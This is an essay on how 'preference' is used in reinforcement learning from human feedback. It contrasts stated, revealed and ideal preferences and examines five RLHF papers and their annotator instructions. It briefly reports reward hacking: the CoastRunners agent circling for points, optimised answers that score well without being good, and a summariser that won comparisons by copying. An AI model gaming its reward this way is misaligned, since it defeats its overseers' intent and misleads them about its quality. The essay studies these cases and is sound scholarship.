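# Revealed, Stated and Ideal Preferences in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

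## Three meanings of "preference", and how RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' own answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer uses many such judgements to build a scoring model, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers earn high scores. The people who compare the answers, usually for pay, are called annotators (some papers write "labeler" or "rater"). Papers about RLHF often describe the resulting model as aligned with "human preferences".

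Aligning a model means making it conform to an alignment target. Preferences are one possible target, but economists and philosophers use the word in at least three senses. In each sense, a preference is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. The senses differ in what determines the ranking.

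A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, with no real consequences for them. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they prefer when those choices have real consequences for them. An ideal preference, which some writers call an informed or reflectively endorsed preference, is what a person would prefer if they were informed and reasoning well. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, makes the same three-way distinction and uses people ranking AI outputs as its example of training on stated preferences.

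### One request, two responses

Suppose a user has written a short story and asks a chatbot for an opinion on it. Response A praises the story. Response B points out that the ending is too sudden and that the two sisters talk exactly alike.

An annotator who has never met the user sees both responses and marks B as better, because comments on particular passages seem more helpful than praise. But after praise, this user thanks the chatbot, comes back the next day with another story and sends the first one to a magazine unchanged. After criticism, the user closes the window and stays away for a week. If the user knew, as a good editor would, that both faults are real and that the magazine rejects stories for less, the user would rather have had B. So the stated and ideal preferences favour B, while the revealed preference favours A.

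Small changes in the facts can change which preferences agree. Perhaps the annotator has four minutes, skips the story and marks A because it is friendlier, while the user, who sees both responses, spends the evening redrafting along the lines of B. And perhaps the sudden ending was the best thing in the story, as any good editor would have said, so an informed user would have preferred A. With only two responses, at least two of the three preferences must agree, but the annotator's mark doesn't show which two. The mark also comes from someone other than the person who wrote the story, and that gap would remain even if everyone involved were perfectly consistent.

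### Revealed preference

Economists once explained choice by pleasure, holding that a person preferred X to Y because X gave more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to "start anew", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He wanted to define preference by choice alone, without reference to the chooser's mind.

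In the simplest version of revealed preference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they picked X from a set of options that also contained Y. To get a usable ranking from these choices, economists add a consistency condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person picks X when Y is available, they must never pick Y and leave X from another set that contains both.

A choice reveals a preference only among the options that were available. A chatbot user who received only Response A never turned Response B down. If the user came back the next day, that is some evidence about A, but the user was choosing whether to return, not choosing between A and B.

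Choices can also mislead when the available options are known. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna is offered a fruit basket containing only one apple and politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. She likes apples equally in both cases, but an observer who saw only the first would conclude that she prefers to have no fruit.

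Most economists did not follow Samuelson all the way, and the more common view today treats a preference as a ranking in someone's mind and a choice as evidence of it. Some still defend the stricter reading, as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer did in 2008 when they argued that standard economics does not address mental processes at all. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds instead that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so preferences cannot be reduced to choices. An important argument for his view is that people act on their beliefs as well as their wants. Someone who sees only which course of study a student chooses cannot separate what the student wants from what the student thinks the course will lead to. Similarly, the user who sends the story off unchanged may want above all to be published, and may send it because Response A's praise led them to believe it was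 ready.

### Stated preference

Researchers can ask people what they value instead of inferring it from their behavior, and for some questions asking is the only option. Nobody buys a clean coastline or the survival of a species they will never see, so economists use surveys to estimate what such things are worth to people. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup, who proposed in 1947 that researchers ask people to state values for things that markets do not trade. It identifies a 1963 study by Robert Davis as the first application. By 2011 the literature included at least 7,500 studies.

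Stated-preference surveys have two common formats. In contingent valuation, the researcher asks whether the respondent would vote for a change at a specified cost. In a choice experiment, the respondent picks between two or more described options, which is close to what an annotator does with two chatbot answers.

Economists distrusted these surveys from early on. Johnston and colleagues quote Anthony Scott's 1965 remark: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." The worry was hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say when their answer has no consequences and what they do when their choice has them. It became a legal issue after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when the damage claims raised the question of what an unspoiled coast was worth to people who did not use it.

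Researchers have since measured the gap many times by asking people the same question with and without real money at stake. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had used the same method for the hypothetical and the actual amounts. Across 83 observations, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high, the largest about 25. The gap was also larger for larger sums. In their model, people who said they would pay $10 paid about $10, while people who said $32.50 paid about half that.

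Other reviews report different figures. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* reports an average overstatement of 21%. Kanya (2019) reports an average ratio of 3.2 but a pooled estimate of 1.79. The reviews also disagree about whether choice formats help. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with them, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstate willingness to pay more than direct questions do.

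These ratios do not transfer to RLHF, where annotators name no prices, but the pattern of where the bias appears may. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed nearly sixty studies in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. Many of these found bias in how much people would pay in total, or in whether they would buy at all, but no bias in the rate at which people traded one feature against another. An annotator choosing between A and B is doing something closer to trading features, so these findings give some reason to trust comparisons more than answers to "would you want this?".

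The same review also covers an experiment in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias over a voucher for themselves. The experimenters' explanation was that people enjoy looking good in their own eyes, and a hypothetical answer lets them do so without giving any money. The same is probably true, to a small degree, when people say they prefer frank criticism of their short story to flattery.

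Survey researchers' remedy is to make the answers count. Johnston and colleagues call a survey consequential when respondents see some chance both that their answers will influence the decision and that they will have to pay for the outcome if it goes ahead. Annotation for RLHF meets only the first condition, because annotators' marks influence the model but annotators do not bear the consequences.

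According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an answer to "which do you prefer?" can count either as verbal behaviour or as a report of what the speaker finds on looking inward. An annotator's tick can therefore be treated as a choice that reveals a preference, but it reveals only which box a paid worker ticks under the task's instructions. The worker may have something at stake, such as pay or a quality check, that depends on following those instructions. To infer what the worker would want from a chatbot, one has to read the tick as a statement.

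### Ideal preference

The third idea comes from the view in ethics that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This view has difficulty with wants that rest on a mistake. Our user wants to send the story to a certain magazine without knowing that it has stopped taking fiction, and satisfying that wish does the user no good. Malicious wishes are also a problem for this view, since it seems odd to count someone's desire to see a rival fail as part of their own welfare.

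Some philosophers filter preferences, excluding the kinds that should not count. Others refine them, replacing a person's actual preferences with those they would have under better conditions. Richard Arneson (1989) takes the second approach, defining a person's ideally considered preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning.

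The best-known related idea in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes it as a proposal to align AI with an idealised version of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

Nobody can observe an ideal preference directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from their present preferences and circumstances. Filtering preferences makes paternalism hard to avoid if somebody else decides which of your wishes count. In the short story example, an outsider can guess that the user would want to hear about real faults, but might underrate how much this user, who writes on Sundays and has no ambition to publish, simply wanted to share something. Some methods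 try to get closer to informed judgement by giving annotators more time, evidence or help, but they still collect only the answers that annotators give.

### Gabriel's six alignment targets

These distinctions entered the discussion of AI alignment well before most people had used a chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind separated six things that a person might want an AI agent to conform to. The right-hand column of the table applies each to the short-story request; those applications are not Gabriel's.

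| Target | The agent does | With the short story |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | Either response complies; the user asked for an opinion and got one |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means by the instruction | Depends on whether the user meant "tell me it's good" or "help me redraft" |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour reveals they prefer | A, if the user returns after praise and leaves after criticism |
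| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | B, if the faults are real and the user hopes to publish |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the user | Probably B, unless criticism at this stage would make a beginner give up |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | An honest opinion, whichever response that is |

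Gabriel uses "ideal preferences" in the abstract and "informed preferences" in the body of the paper to mean the same thing. He considers the targets in order, and problems with each lead him to the next. Instructions fail when the agent takes them too literally, as in the story of King Midas. Intentions are a better target, but people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful.

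Revealed preferences look attractive at that point, because an agent can actually get data on behaviour and welfare economists have studied the approach for decades. Gabriel is discussing inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and works out what reward the person seems to be pursuing. His practical objection is that many reward functions fit any one stretch of behaviour. The user who comes back after Response A may enjoy praise, may have found the chatbot quick, or may have another story to finish and no one else to show it to. To pick one explanation, the observer has to make controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Behavioural data also covers only the situations that people actually meet, so there is little of it for rare cases such as emergencies, where getting the preference right could matter a good deal.

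Even if an agent could infer revealed preferences perfectly, there would still be a philosophical question about why they should have any authority over what it does. Gabriel gives three reasons for doubt. First, people choose things that harm them because they are ignorant or addicted, discount the future steeply, or want to hurt themselves. Second, people have preferences about how others live, such as a neighbour's sexuality, and an agent that counted these automatically could end up restricting the neighbour's freedom. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel draws on Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in comfort. An agent that served such a person's preferences would help keep their circumstances as they are.

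Informed preferences deal with errors that come from missing information and poor reasoning, but observation alone can't identify them. The designer must apply what Gabriel calls a corrective lens or filter to the preferences people actually show, and somebody has to decide what counts as a correction. Better information also doesn't rule out bad goals. Gabriel follows David Hume in holding that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including harm to oneself or others. A malicious person who is perfectly informed may just be more effective at causing harm.

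A stronger notion of rationality would also require a rational person to choose worthwhile ends. Kant, Derek Parfit and Sen have all defended versions of this view. Gabriel does not adopt it because philosophers disagree about whether reason can determine which ends are worthwhile and, among those who think it can, about which ends those are. He considers interests next, then values. He concludes that AI should follow principles that combine elements of several targets, and that the hard part is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

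Gabriel's list does not include stated preferences. The nearest entry is revealed preferences, but he says the most developed versions of that view use preferences shown in a person's behaviour "rather than through expressed opinion". He mentions several versions, so he may not have meant to exclude expressed opinion altogether. Still, he neither defines it nor raises objections specific to it, even though it is what RLHF collects.

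Adding a seventh line, "the agent does what I say I prefer", would not quite fix this. Gabriel deliberately focuses on one person directing one agent, so the "I" in his definitions is the person the agent serves. But when the user with the short story consults an RLHF-trained chatbot, it responds in a way that other people marked as better, for requests that other people wrote.

A year later, Gabriel and Ghazavi identified instructions, intentions and preferences as three prominent answers among AI researchers to the question "alignment with what?" They associated preferences with inverse reinforcement learning and placed reward modelling under the user's true intentions. Reward modelling, in which a system learns its reward from human oversight, is the central component of RLHF. On that classification, RLHF aims to make a model do what users mean, and annotators' marks are used to find out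 what that is. This position is reasonable, though it fits awkwardly with the phrase "human preferences".

### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts with a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model can write fluently about short stories, but it may respond to a request for an opinion with another request or a page of a blog. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in three steps, though they vary the details and sometimes skip a step.

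In the first step, annotators write good answers, called demonstrations, to a collection of requests, and the developers train the model to imitate these answers. For the story, an annotator might write a short critique with one compliment and two suggestions. Annotators don't compare answers at this stage. A demonstration shows how a person answers when asked to write an exemplary answer, which may differ from the answer that person would like to receive.

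Next, the model from the first step produces two or more answers to each request, and annotators mark which is better, as with Responses A and B. The developers then train a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score, so that the answers annotators favoured tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The formula that links scores to choices relies on its own assumptions. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, including answers to requests that no annotator has seen.

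The last step is optimisation. The assistant answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If annotators generally marked answers like B above answers like A, the assistant will name faults more often when it replies to hopeful writers. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from where it started, because strong optimisation produces answers that score well without being good. Gabriel describes a simple case of the same failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained on the game's score learned to circle collecting points and never finished the race.

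During optimisation, the reward model stands in for the annotators, and no person judges the answers. Any preferences that RLHF conveys must therefore have entered earlier, most directly through the comparisons, which record annotators' answers to a question. The basic method does not use the user's later behaviour, although some developers have added signals of that kind. Developers often repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved assistant's answers and refitting the reward model to them, because its scores are least reliable for kinds of answer that annotators have not yet compared.

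## What RLHF papers say they align models with

Researchers have described the annotator comparisons collected in RLHF in several ways. Five papers published between 2017 and 2022 span the method's move from simulated robots to chat assistants.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to language models that continued passages of fiction in a happy or vivid style, or summarised news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models and much closer supervision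 of the people judging the summaries.

The last two papers are about general assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which carries out written requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built a chat assistant at Anthropic.

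Five papers are a tiny sample, and they are not independent. OpenAI researchers worked on the first four. Paul Christiano co-wrote those four, and Dario Amodei co-wrote all but the InstructGPT paper. The five can show what some researchers claimed and collected, but not how common such claims or data are. They are also too old to show how developers describe their training today.

| Paper | Claimed target | Question asked | Who answered | Caveat given |
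|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "human preferences", with "complex human values" as the long-term hope | In which of two clips do better things happen? | Contractors, and for some tasks the researchers | Contractors make mistakes and may be inconsistent with one another |
| Ziegler and colleagues | "human preferences" | Which of four continuations is happiest, or most vivid? Which of four summaries is best? | Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company | Annotators did not judge quality in the way the researchers intended |
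| Stiennon and colleagues | "human preferences", and also "the designer's preferences" | Which of two summaries is better? | Hired annotators, trained to agree with the researchers | Researchers' labels are a poor standard for tasks on which people disagree |
| Ouyang and colleagues | "user intent", and also the "stated preferences" of a specific group | How do these four to nine outputs rank, given what the user probably wanted? | About 40 contractors | The annotators are not the users, and the users do not represent everyone affected |
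| Bai and colleagues | "human preferences", and in one heading "Human Values" | Which of two replies is more helpful and honest? In hostile testing, which is more harmful? | Crowdworkers, who also wrote the requests | The researchers leave open how a deployed model ought to behave |

Each question in the third column asks the annotator to apply a standard that the researchers chose, such as happiness or helpfulness, rather than to pick the option they would want for themselves.

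### Preferences between video clips

Christiano and colleagues give "preference" a formal meaning. They write σ¹ ≻ σ² to record that the human preferred clip 1 to clip 2. A reward function r "generates" the human's preferences if the human prefers clip 1 whenever

r(clip 1) > r(clip 2),

where r(clip) is the sum of the rewards for every step in the clip. The agent's goal, put informally, is to behave in ways the human prefers while asking the human as few questions as possible. Nothing in the definition concerns desire, benefit or consequences. It requires only that someone picks one clip over the other.

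The preferences need not come from a person. To test the method, the researchers sometimes replaced the human with a program that could read the task's true score and always picked the higher-scoring clip. They write about this program's "preferences" too, and nobody would take them to mean that the program wanted anything.

When people chose between clips, their instructions determined much of what they chose. In the racing game Enduro, one version of the task favours clips in which the car overtakes others, and another favours clips in which it stays level with the traffic. Someone who followed both sets of instructions would "prefer" opposite clips without any change of taste.

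The standard scoring for the robot tasks penalises large torques, meaning forceful twisting of the joints. Someone watching a clip cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty, on the grounds that a score including it poorly represents human preferences over the clips. That is true of preferences formed by watching the clips, but an engineer who had to replace the worn motors would presumably prefer the gentler robot. The paper's "human preferences" are therefore the preferences of someone who knows only what the clip shows, and these are some way from ideal preferences.

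Christiano and colleagues open with the worry that the objectives of AI systems may not match "our values", and they end by hoping that powerful systems can serve "complex human values". They don't claim that contractors' picks already express such values. They accurately describe the human's part in training as "stating their preferences".

### Preferences the researchers did not want

In Ziegler and colleagues' fiction task, annotators read an excerpt from a book and chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. An annotator who loved bleak novels would still have to choose the cheerful one. These choices taught the model what people count as happy prose, so the researchers could then produce more of it. The choices did not show whether anyone preferred to read happy prose.

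The summarisation tasks caused more trouble. Annotators chose the trained model's summaries over human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers, who looked at the output and found that the model did little except copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

The researchers' instructions told annotators to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some annotators judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary was copied. They concluded that the annotators had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

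Ziegler and colleagues treated a model's 96% win rate in comparisons as a problem with the data. If annotators' preferences had been the real target, that result would have been a success, so they must have been judging the annotators by another standard, their own idea of a good summary. They also write that testing a model on the same pool of annotators who trained it shows that it fits those annotators' judgements, but not that the judgements capture "what we really care about".

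The researchers' own standard was not very consistent either. When two of them each picked the best of four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers often rated outputs themselves to check progress, but felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those ratings and did so only once.

### Annotators as stand-ins for the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by training the annotators. They define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired people to compare summaries because they had limited capacity to do it themselves. New annotators practised on a shared set of examples, and for some of these the researchers immediately told them which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough,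 continued to measure agreement throughout, and dismissed the weakest.

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins, the two rates are hard to tell apart. By this measure, annotators matched researchers' judgments about as well as other researchers did.

Training and selecting annotators to agree with the researchers is sensible for summaries, because the researchers had thought about what makes a summary faithful and wanted many more comparisons than they could make themselves. But it also means that the annotators' agreement with the researchers is weak evidence about what people in general prefer.

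In their discussion of wider effects, Stiennon and colleagues write that their main motive is to align algorithms with "the designer's preferences". This describes their procedure better than the "human preferences" of the abstract. But they also suggest that learning from human preferences may make applications such as video recommendation "more aligned with human well-being". Within a few sentences, they move from the designer's preferences to people's preferences, and then to people's well-being, which Gabriel lists as a separate target.

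They do say "may", and they are comparing with systems that optimise crude measures and end up promoting click-bait. Annotators' careful comparisons could well be an improvement on those measures. But showing that people benefit from what annotators mark as better would take a further argument. For a summary the argument is short, since readers generally want accuracy. For our user's short story, we would have to work out whether the user is better off hearing about the sudden ending.

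Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that people may disagree about how a model should behave in more complex tasks. In those cases, they think researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and they recommend that people from affected groups help define good behaviour and work as annotators.

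### InstructGPT and "stated preferences"

Ouyang and colleagues mainly aim to align language models with "user intent", as they put it in their abstract, rather than with preferences. They also say they want models to act in accordance with the user's intention. This fits how Gabriel and Ghazavi classify reward modelling.

The researchers asked annotators to infer the intent of the user who wrote each request and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. An annotator given the short-story request would have had to guess whether the writer wanted encouragement or an edit. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator's guess could differ from what the user intended.

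"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" says that its procedure aligns GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". This claim goes no further than the training data can support, and it appears in the introduction, where most readers will see it. It is a counterexample to the charge that RLHF researchers mistake annotators' answers for human preferences in general.

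"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" has a section called "Who are we aligning to?". It notes that the literature often describes alignment with terms such as "human preferences" or "human values". It describes its own models as aligned to the preferences of a set of annotators, which were influenced by the instructions they received, by doing the work as a paid job, and by who gave the instructions.

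Several groups influenced what the model learned. The annotators were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, who were an unusual selection because for most of the project they came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

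Ouyang and colleagues also distinguish customers from the people who use their products. They note that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. They don't claim that annotators, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences, and they add that nobody can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

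Other parts of the paper are less carefully worded. In the paragraph that ends with "stated preferences of a specific group", the researchers first write that the technique uses "human preferences" as a reward signal. A few paragraphs later they conclude that fine-tuning with "human preferences" significantly improves models' behaviour. Their main evaluation measure, "human preference ratings", consists of judgements by their own annotators. Someone who read only those lines would get the impression that the qualified sentence was meant to prevent.

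There is some evidence that the result extends beyond the original annotators. The researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the first group. In another test, the researchers split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for annotators whose comparisons were in the training data. But the second group came from the same suppliers as the first, and all five groups in the other test were the researchers' own annotators. The results therefore support a claim about the preferences of annotators like these, and the researchers say that broader groups of users need more study.

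The researchers also used the word "preference" for judgments made under different instructions in training and testing. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, they prioritised helpfulness to the user during training. In the final evaluations they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about". If a user asked for a fake restaurant review, an annotator could reasonably mark a convincing fake as better during training and worse in the final evaluations.

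### Helpful and harmless, "as they see fit"

Bai and colleagues, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because, they write, their goal was to test training techniques and not to define those words. They chose regular workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, without checking whether the workers shared the researchers' judgements. Workers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor compared with earlier work.

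Stiennon and colleagues did better on this measure, but the two figures reflect different aims. High agreement suggests that annotators have learned the researchers' standard. Low agreement could mean that they were careless or that they kept a standard of their own, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. Both teams describe what they collected as human preferences.

The Anthropic workers were closer to being users than the other annotators were. They wrote their own requests, saw two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the reply they chose. Their choices carried a trace of revealed preference, because a worker who picked a dull reply had to carry on from it. But they were still paid to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and they didn't need it for anything outside the task.

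The researchers did not expect workers to check facts thoroughly, and they report that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. A worker who had clicked the links might well have chosen differently, so these choices are poor evidence of informed preferences.

The word "preference" fits the harmlessness data worst. Bai and colleagues collected it by asking workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the more harmful of its two replies. Their datasets contain about 44,000 such comparisons and about 118,000 for helpfulness. They call all of these "expressed human preferences". But a worker who picks the more harmful reply, as instructed, doesn't prefer it in any of the three senses. A developer can still use the answer by counting the other reply as better.

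Later that year, Anthropic researchers summarised the procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022), writing that a crowdworker labels the reply "deemed more helpful or harmless", depending on the task. In the harmlessness task, workers had actually picked the more harmful reply. This makes no difference for training, because picking the more harmful reply of a pair also identifies the less harmful one. But the company's own researchers had simplified the description within eight months, so it would not be surprising if outsiders lost more of the detail.

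The paper makes its broadest claim in a heading, which states that "Alignment with Human Values" brings many benefits with almost no loss of performance. As evidence, it reports that RLHF maintained or improved larger models' scores on standard language tests and could be combined with training in specialised skills such as programming. These results concern performance, but they don't show that the crowdworkers' choices amounted to human values.

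Near the end, Bai and colleagues are much more modest. They write that they let crowdworkers' common sense define good behaviour and avoided the question of how deployed models should behave, which they do not think researchers alone should answer. They raise the possibility that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a public dataset of comparisons and give more of society a say in its contents.

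### When clicks are called preferences

All five papers trained models on comparisons that people made on request. Writers on alignment sometimes describe the field's reliance on preferences differently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report that Gabriel worked on, illustrates it with users' clicks. Clicks are behaviour, so they could count as revealed preferences, whereas the five papers collected answers to a question. A reader of the report could wrongly conclude that RLHF had learned from what people do.

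This mistake is easy to make, partly because both kinds of data can be used to train the same kind of model. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to earlier work on ranking search results, in which some researchers learned from explicit ratings and others from clicks. In both cases the model is trained on pairs in which one item beat the other, and the fitting procedure is the same whether a search user clicked the winner or a contractor selected it.

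Stiennon and colleagues use click-bait on YouTube as their example of what happens when a system optimises a rough proxy for what its designer intends. They present learning from people's comparisons as a possible remedy. A reader who counts clicks as "preferences" would miss this contrast, and might blame RLHF for the faults of engagement-driven recommendation or wrongly assume that it had evidence about behaviour.

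### Is "preference" harmless shorthand?

There is a good defence of the researchers' vocabulary. Technical fields often borrow ordinary words, such as "reward" for a numerical score. Christiano and colleagues define preference as a recorded ordering of two clips, and they use the word in that sense even for a program that reads the score. All five papers identify who did the comparing. A researcher in the field who reads "human-preferred output" will understand "the output the annotators picked", and will build the same reward model whichever phrase is used.

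One way to test the defence is to replace "human preferences" with "annotators' choices" and check whether the claim still holds. It often does. Stiennon and colleagues say that they train a model to predict the summary that humans prefer, and the substitution changes nothing important. They themselves refer to "labeler preferences" when explaining that the reward model represents these imperfectly.

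Bai and colleagues argue that, because their scoring model predicts choices accurately, people who interact with the trained assistant will prefer it to other models at a predictable rate. This holds, they add, if the crowdworkers represent those people well and the scores stay within the tested range. The claim is reasonable under these conditions, which keep it from extending the choices of a small workforce to everyone.

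A third kind of sentence becomes weaker when "annotators' choices" replaces "preferences". "Alignment with annotators' choices has many benefits" is a much smaller claim than the original heading. Similarly, the suggestion that learning from human preferences could improve well-being becomes a suggestion that learning from annotators' choices could do so, and a reader would at once ask why. The word "preference" makes the original sentences more persuasive because it ordinarily implies that the people concerned want the outcome and have some claim to get it.

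RLHF researchers have also examined their own vocabulary. In 2023, Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick wrote a history of RLHF that distinguishes costs, rewards and preferences, which the method combines from different traditions, and sets out the assumptions involved. Their history is some evidence that people in the field had noticed the problem.

The charge of conflation is therefore too strong if it is about what these researchers understood. Ziegler and colleagues saw that annotators were judging something the researchers had not intended, and Ouyang and colleagues named both the kind of preference and the group. The charge is fairer as a criticism of titles, headings and summary sentences, which often make broader claims than the data can support. This is easy to avoid, since InstructGPT's phrase "stated preferences of a specific group of people" is only a few words longer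 than "human preferences".

Even that phrase may be too strong, because annotators who marked an answer as better might have been applying the researchers' instructions or guessing what a stranger wanted, rather than reporting their own preference.

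## What annotators are asked, and whose view their answers give

An annotator may mark Response B as better than Response A for several reasons. They may prefer B themselves. They may be guessing what the user wanted, whatever their own taste. Or they may be applying the developer's rules, such as a rule against empty praise. The annotator clicks the same button in each case, so the reward model learns from the choice without the reason for it.

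One way these tasks differ is in what would make an answer mistaken. Annotators who report which response they like can hardly be mistaken, unless they click the wrong one. Annotators who guess which response the user wanted are mistaken if the user wanted the other, which the developer could find out by asking the user. Annotators who apply a rule are mistaken if they misapply it, and whoever wrote the rule can check that without knowing what the annotator or the user likes.

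An annotator's answer is plainly their own stated preference only when they report what they like. An annotator who judges what someone else would like is stating a belief about that person, just as someone who buys a thriller for an uncle is acting on a belief about the uncle's taste. When annotators apply a rule, their marks are evidence of what the rule's author wants, since a conscientious annotator would give the same mark even if they disliked the response.

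In practice, annotators mix the three tasks. An annotator who finds a rule unclear relies on their own taste, and one who has to guess what a stranger wants often starts from what they would want in the stranger's place.

### InstructGPT's instructions

Ouyang and colleagues print an excerpt from the instructions annotators followed in the final evaluations of InstructGPT. The training instructions put the criteria in a different order, and the researchers kept revising their instructions during the project, sometimes because a passage was confusing or inconsistent.

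The annotator starts with a user's request and several outputs. The request may be indirect. For example, a user might paste in film reviews labelled by sentiment, ending with an unlabelled one, and the annotator has to work out that the user wants the last review classified. The annotator then judges whether each output is helpful, truthful and harmless.

To judge helpfulness, annotators largely have to guess what the user wanted. A helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Other instructions under the same heading are closer to rules set by the developer. Outputs should be clear, should not ramble, and should not assume that "football" means the American game, so an American annotator has to set aside their own first reading of the word.

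Truthfulness is a rule that can override the annotator's guess about what the user wants. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good output rejects the premise. The annotator should not reward an output for supplying the lurid story the user may have wanted, or even for replying that the matter isn't totally clear.

The harmlessness instructions are also mostly rules. Outputs should not denigrate groups, promote violence or give bad real-world advice. But sexual or violent writing counts as a fault only if the user didn't ask for it, so the annotator has to consider what the user wanted.

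The researchers also tell annotators that when the criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. The annotator should still favour an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, therapy or loan applications. If two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the annotator should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if the task doesn't make clear which one that is.

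For borderline cases, the researchers' guiding principle is that annotators should ask which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help you" with the task. Answering that question involves all three tasks. Annotators report which output they would like better, but since they didn't submit the task themselves, they have to guess what a person who did would want. They also have to judge the output as coming from a customer assistant, a role that the developer chose and that has its own standards of conduct. Many people would enjoy a crude joke from a friend but object to the same joke from their bank's help line.

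The instructions explicitly ask for the annotator's own preference only near the end, for cases that the earlier lines leave open. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to "stated preferences", a phrase that fits this part of the task best. Nobody can tell from the rankings how often annotators decided this way. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) raises the same problem about annotation guidelines in general. Annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item, and the paper proposes that they report the guidelines along with the label.

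Before ranking outputs, InstructGPT's annotators rated each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice, expressed a moral judgement, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Their answers would help someone guess why they had ranked an output last, but the researchers trained the reward model on the rankings alone.

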